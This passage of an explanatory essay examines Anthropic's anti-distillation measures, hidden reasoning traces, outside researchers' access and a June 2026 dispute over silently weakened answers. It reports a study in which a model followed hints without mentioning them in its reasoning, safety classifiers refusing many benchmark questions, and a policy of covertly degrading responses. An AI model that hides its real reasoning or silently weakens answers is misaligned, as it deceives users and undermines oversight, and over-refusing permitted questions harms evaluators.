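The number is plausible. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens. At current Opus 5.5 prices, Anthropic would earn $4 million from a trillion tokens if they were all uncached input and $20 million if they were all output. Five trillion would bring in between $20 million and $100 million, or less with caching. That is a substantial sum, but not a large sacrifice for a company whose annual revenue is in the billions. Some of it may never have been income, because the resellers often used stolen cards and API keys.

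Giving up this revenue shows that Anthropic isn't maximising its short-term income, but not that it is acting for safety. A company that cared only about its lead might also give up $100 million in sales to keep a rival from catching up.

According to The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs*, Amazon has certain rights to distil Anthropic's models, and some of its engineers are using them to build smaller, cheaper models for internal use. Amazon's permission seems to come from a commercial agreement, which fits the competition objection, although a smaller model that stays inside Amazon poses much less risk than one that anyone can download.

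Anthropic probably has both safety and commercial motives, and they usually support the same restrictions. If a developer with strong safeguards wanted to distil Claude for a competing product, the commercial motive would still be a reason to refuse, but the safety motive might not. Anthropic's terms of service forbid such distillation without its authorisation, however safe the product would be.

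### AI companies' own use of other people's work

Many people find Anthropic's complaint about others copying Claude hypocritical, because Anthropic trained Claude on huge amounts of text without the authors' permission. Fortune (2026) mentioned the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of taking their books from shadow libraries (websites that distribute pirated copies).

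Anthropic's legal defense is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, before the settlement, a federal judge accepted this defense for training on the books in that case, but not for Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies. In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic still defends its training data as fair use but warns investors about copyright risk, according to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

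Distillers agreed to Anthropic's terms of service and then broke them, often under false names, whereas Anthropic had no contract with most of the authors whose books it trained on. But authors own the copyright in their books, while it is doubtful that anyone owns the copyright in text a model writes by itself. If training on someone else's text is fair use, distillers can make the same argument about Claude's answers, though American courts also consider whether the new work harms the market for the original.

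The fairness objection is strongest against calling distillation theft and weakest against the safety argument, because a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks is equally dangerous however Anthropic obtained its own training data.

### Paying for reasoning that customers can't read

The usual defence of charging for hidden reasoning is that customers are paying for the computation behind a better answer, and generating the trace takes the same computing power whether or not anyone reads it. This is partly reasonable, but customers can't check whether Claude used all those tokens to work on the problem or spent half of them repeating itself.

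Javaheri and colleagues found that traces closely matched bills, which suggests that the companies bill honestly, but they could check this only with an extraction method that the companies want to eliminate. Anthropic could let an independent auditor compare a sample of traces with the bills, which would answer this objection without giving distillers anything.

### What outside researchers can still examine

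Safety researchers use the trace as evidence of how a model reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Outside researchers could have run the same experiment because that model returned its full trace.

On Fable 5.2, an outside researcher would see only a summary. If the summary left out the hint, the researcher couldn't tell whether Claude had failed to mention it or the summariser had dropped it. The result also supports a reply to the objection. Traces are an incomplete record, so losing them matters less than it might seem. But outsiders need the traces to find out how incomplete they are.

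An ordinary researcher now sees no more of Claude's reasoning than any other customer. Anthropic can give selected evaluators more, but its public documents describe no programme through which researchers can apply to read full traces. Panfilov and colleagues found passwords and API keys in the hidden reasoning of published transcripts only because they could extract it. Closing the weakness that allowed this benefited the people whose passwords were at risk, but it also ended an unofficial form of outside scrutiny.

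Evaluators had a separate problem with Fable 5's answers. The classifiers blocked many test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8, as DeepLearning.AI described in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI measured a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's requirement to keep prompts for 30 days would have exposed its private questions.

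Those figures date from June, and Anthropic has since relaxed its biology safeguards. The data-retention rule still applies to Fable 5.2, so an evaluator with secret test questions faces the same choice.

Giving vetted researchers access to full traces seems the obvious compromise. Anthropic already vets organisations that want to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work, and it could vet these researchers in a similar way. Distillers might apply under false names, and Anthropic found in February that they had exploited its security research programmes to set up accounts. Anthropic could reduce that risk by having researchers read traces on its own computers, with no way to download them in bulk.

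### The June 2026 dispute over hidden safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with two kinds of safeguard related to rival developers. The distillation safeguards, like those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, were visible from the start, because Anthropic told users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.

The safeguards for "frontier LLM development" worked differently. They covered requests for help building advanced language models, for example with the software that coordinates training across many chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without notifying the user. It could do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting a small number of its parameters. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic described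 this in the model's system card but left it out of the launch announcement.

Some reports confused the two sets of safeguards. WinBuzzer, for example, wrote that the later change made suspected distillation requests fall back visibly, but they had done so since launch. The confusion is understandable because both sets are meant to hinder competing developers, but one covers requests for help with training software, while the other covers the collection of Claude's output to train a student model.

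Researchers reacted angrily. Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Critics feared that the policy would disrupt academic research and benchmarks. For example, a university researcher who asks Fable 5 why a training run is slow might spend days following a poor answer, or publish a test result that understates the model's ability, without suspecting that Anthropic had weakened the answer on purpose.

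Anthropic changed the policy late the next day, US time. It kept the restriction but made it visible, and flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories. The company apologised and said, "We made the wrong trade-off". Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did "not fully address the trust that has been broken".

Preserved thinking avoids the mistake that caused this dispute, because Anthropic has documented the rules and developers can see when the API applies them. But the dispute still affects how far people trust Anthropic when it hides reasoning. A full trace might reveal that someone had added an instruction to the prompt, because models often restate their instructions as they reason. Customers who see only a summary have to trust that Anthropic no longer secretly weakens answers.
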